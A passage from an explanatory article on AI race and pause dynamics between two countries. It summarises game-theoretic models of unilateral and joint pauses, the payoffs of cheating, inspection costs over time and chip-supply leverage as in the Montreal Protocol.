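|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months and only serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

Like his earlier results, the percentages rest on AI Futures Project's guesses, and also on the assumption that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. The comparisons between rows are more useful than the percentages themselves. A pause by one country helps a great deal only if finishing first ends the danger.

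Some domestic rules could backfire. In Gan's model, a monthly cap on risk lowers the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65% when the follower is left out. When the follower is included and races, the same cap raises the global chance from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader most near the end, when models are most dangerous, so the follower catches up with equally dangerous models and less knowledge of how to control them.

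Supporters of a unilateral pause have two replies. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by foreign governments, so if they race ahead, China might steal each new model soon after it exists. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead. *America First*, a newsletter article, suggests that if Chinese progress depends on American models, slowing the American models might slow both countries without a treaty. It calls this speculation and notes that Chinese researchers have also invented techniques that American companies now use.

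### Pausing together

A joint pause lets the leading country keep its lead but gives each country a reason to cheat. Gan assigns each government a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats undetected and 1.0 if inspectors catch it in time and the race resumes. If inspectors catch cheating in time with probability p, the average payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2p. This falls below 2.5 once p exceeds about 32%, so inspectors can deter cheating without being nearly certain to catch it.

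Inspectors need to catch a secret project before it overtakes the leader. Companies keep adding chips during a pause, so a project that begins later moves faster. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated from the start, 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months if it started after two. Inspectors therefore have to work faster and spend more each year the pause continues. After about 19 months, inspection costs more than each country gains from cooperating instead of racing.

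If inspection cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 32, and if it cost twice as much, neither country would sign. If both promised to do the same safety research, the limit would move from month 19 to about month 25. Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs for illustration, so these dates do not predict how long a real treaty would last. The ten-year hardwired pause would avoid part of the problem, because the stock of training chips would stop growing.

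*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the decision to join an agreement to pause AI development. In the model, a mutual pause is more stable when winning the race brings a smaller advantage, and governments race harder when they are sure that superintelligence is possible. Forecasts of enormous gains from AI can therefore make a pause harder to agree on as well as more expensive.

The Montreal Protocol restricted its members' trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, so staying out meant losing customers and suppliers. AI's nearest equivalent is the supply of advanced chips, which Carlsmith regards as a significant source of leverage because it depends on a very specific chain of companies. But he warns that algorithms are much harder to monitor than chips. As algorithms improve, a country needs fewer chips to train a dangerous model, and each chip outside the agreement matters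 more.
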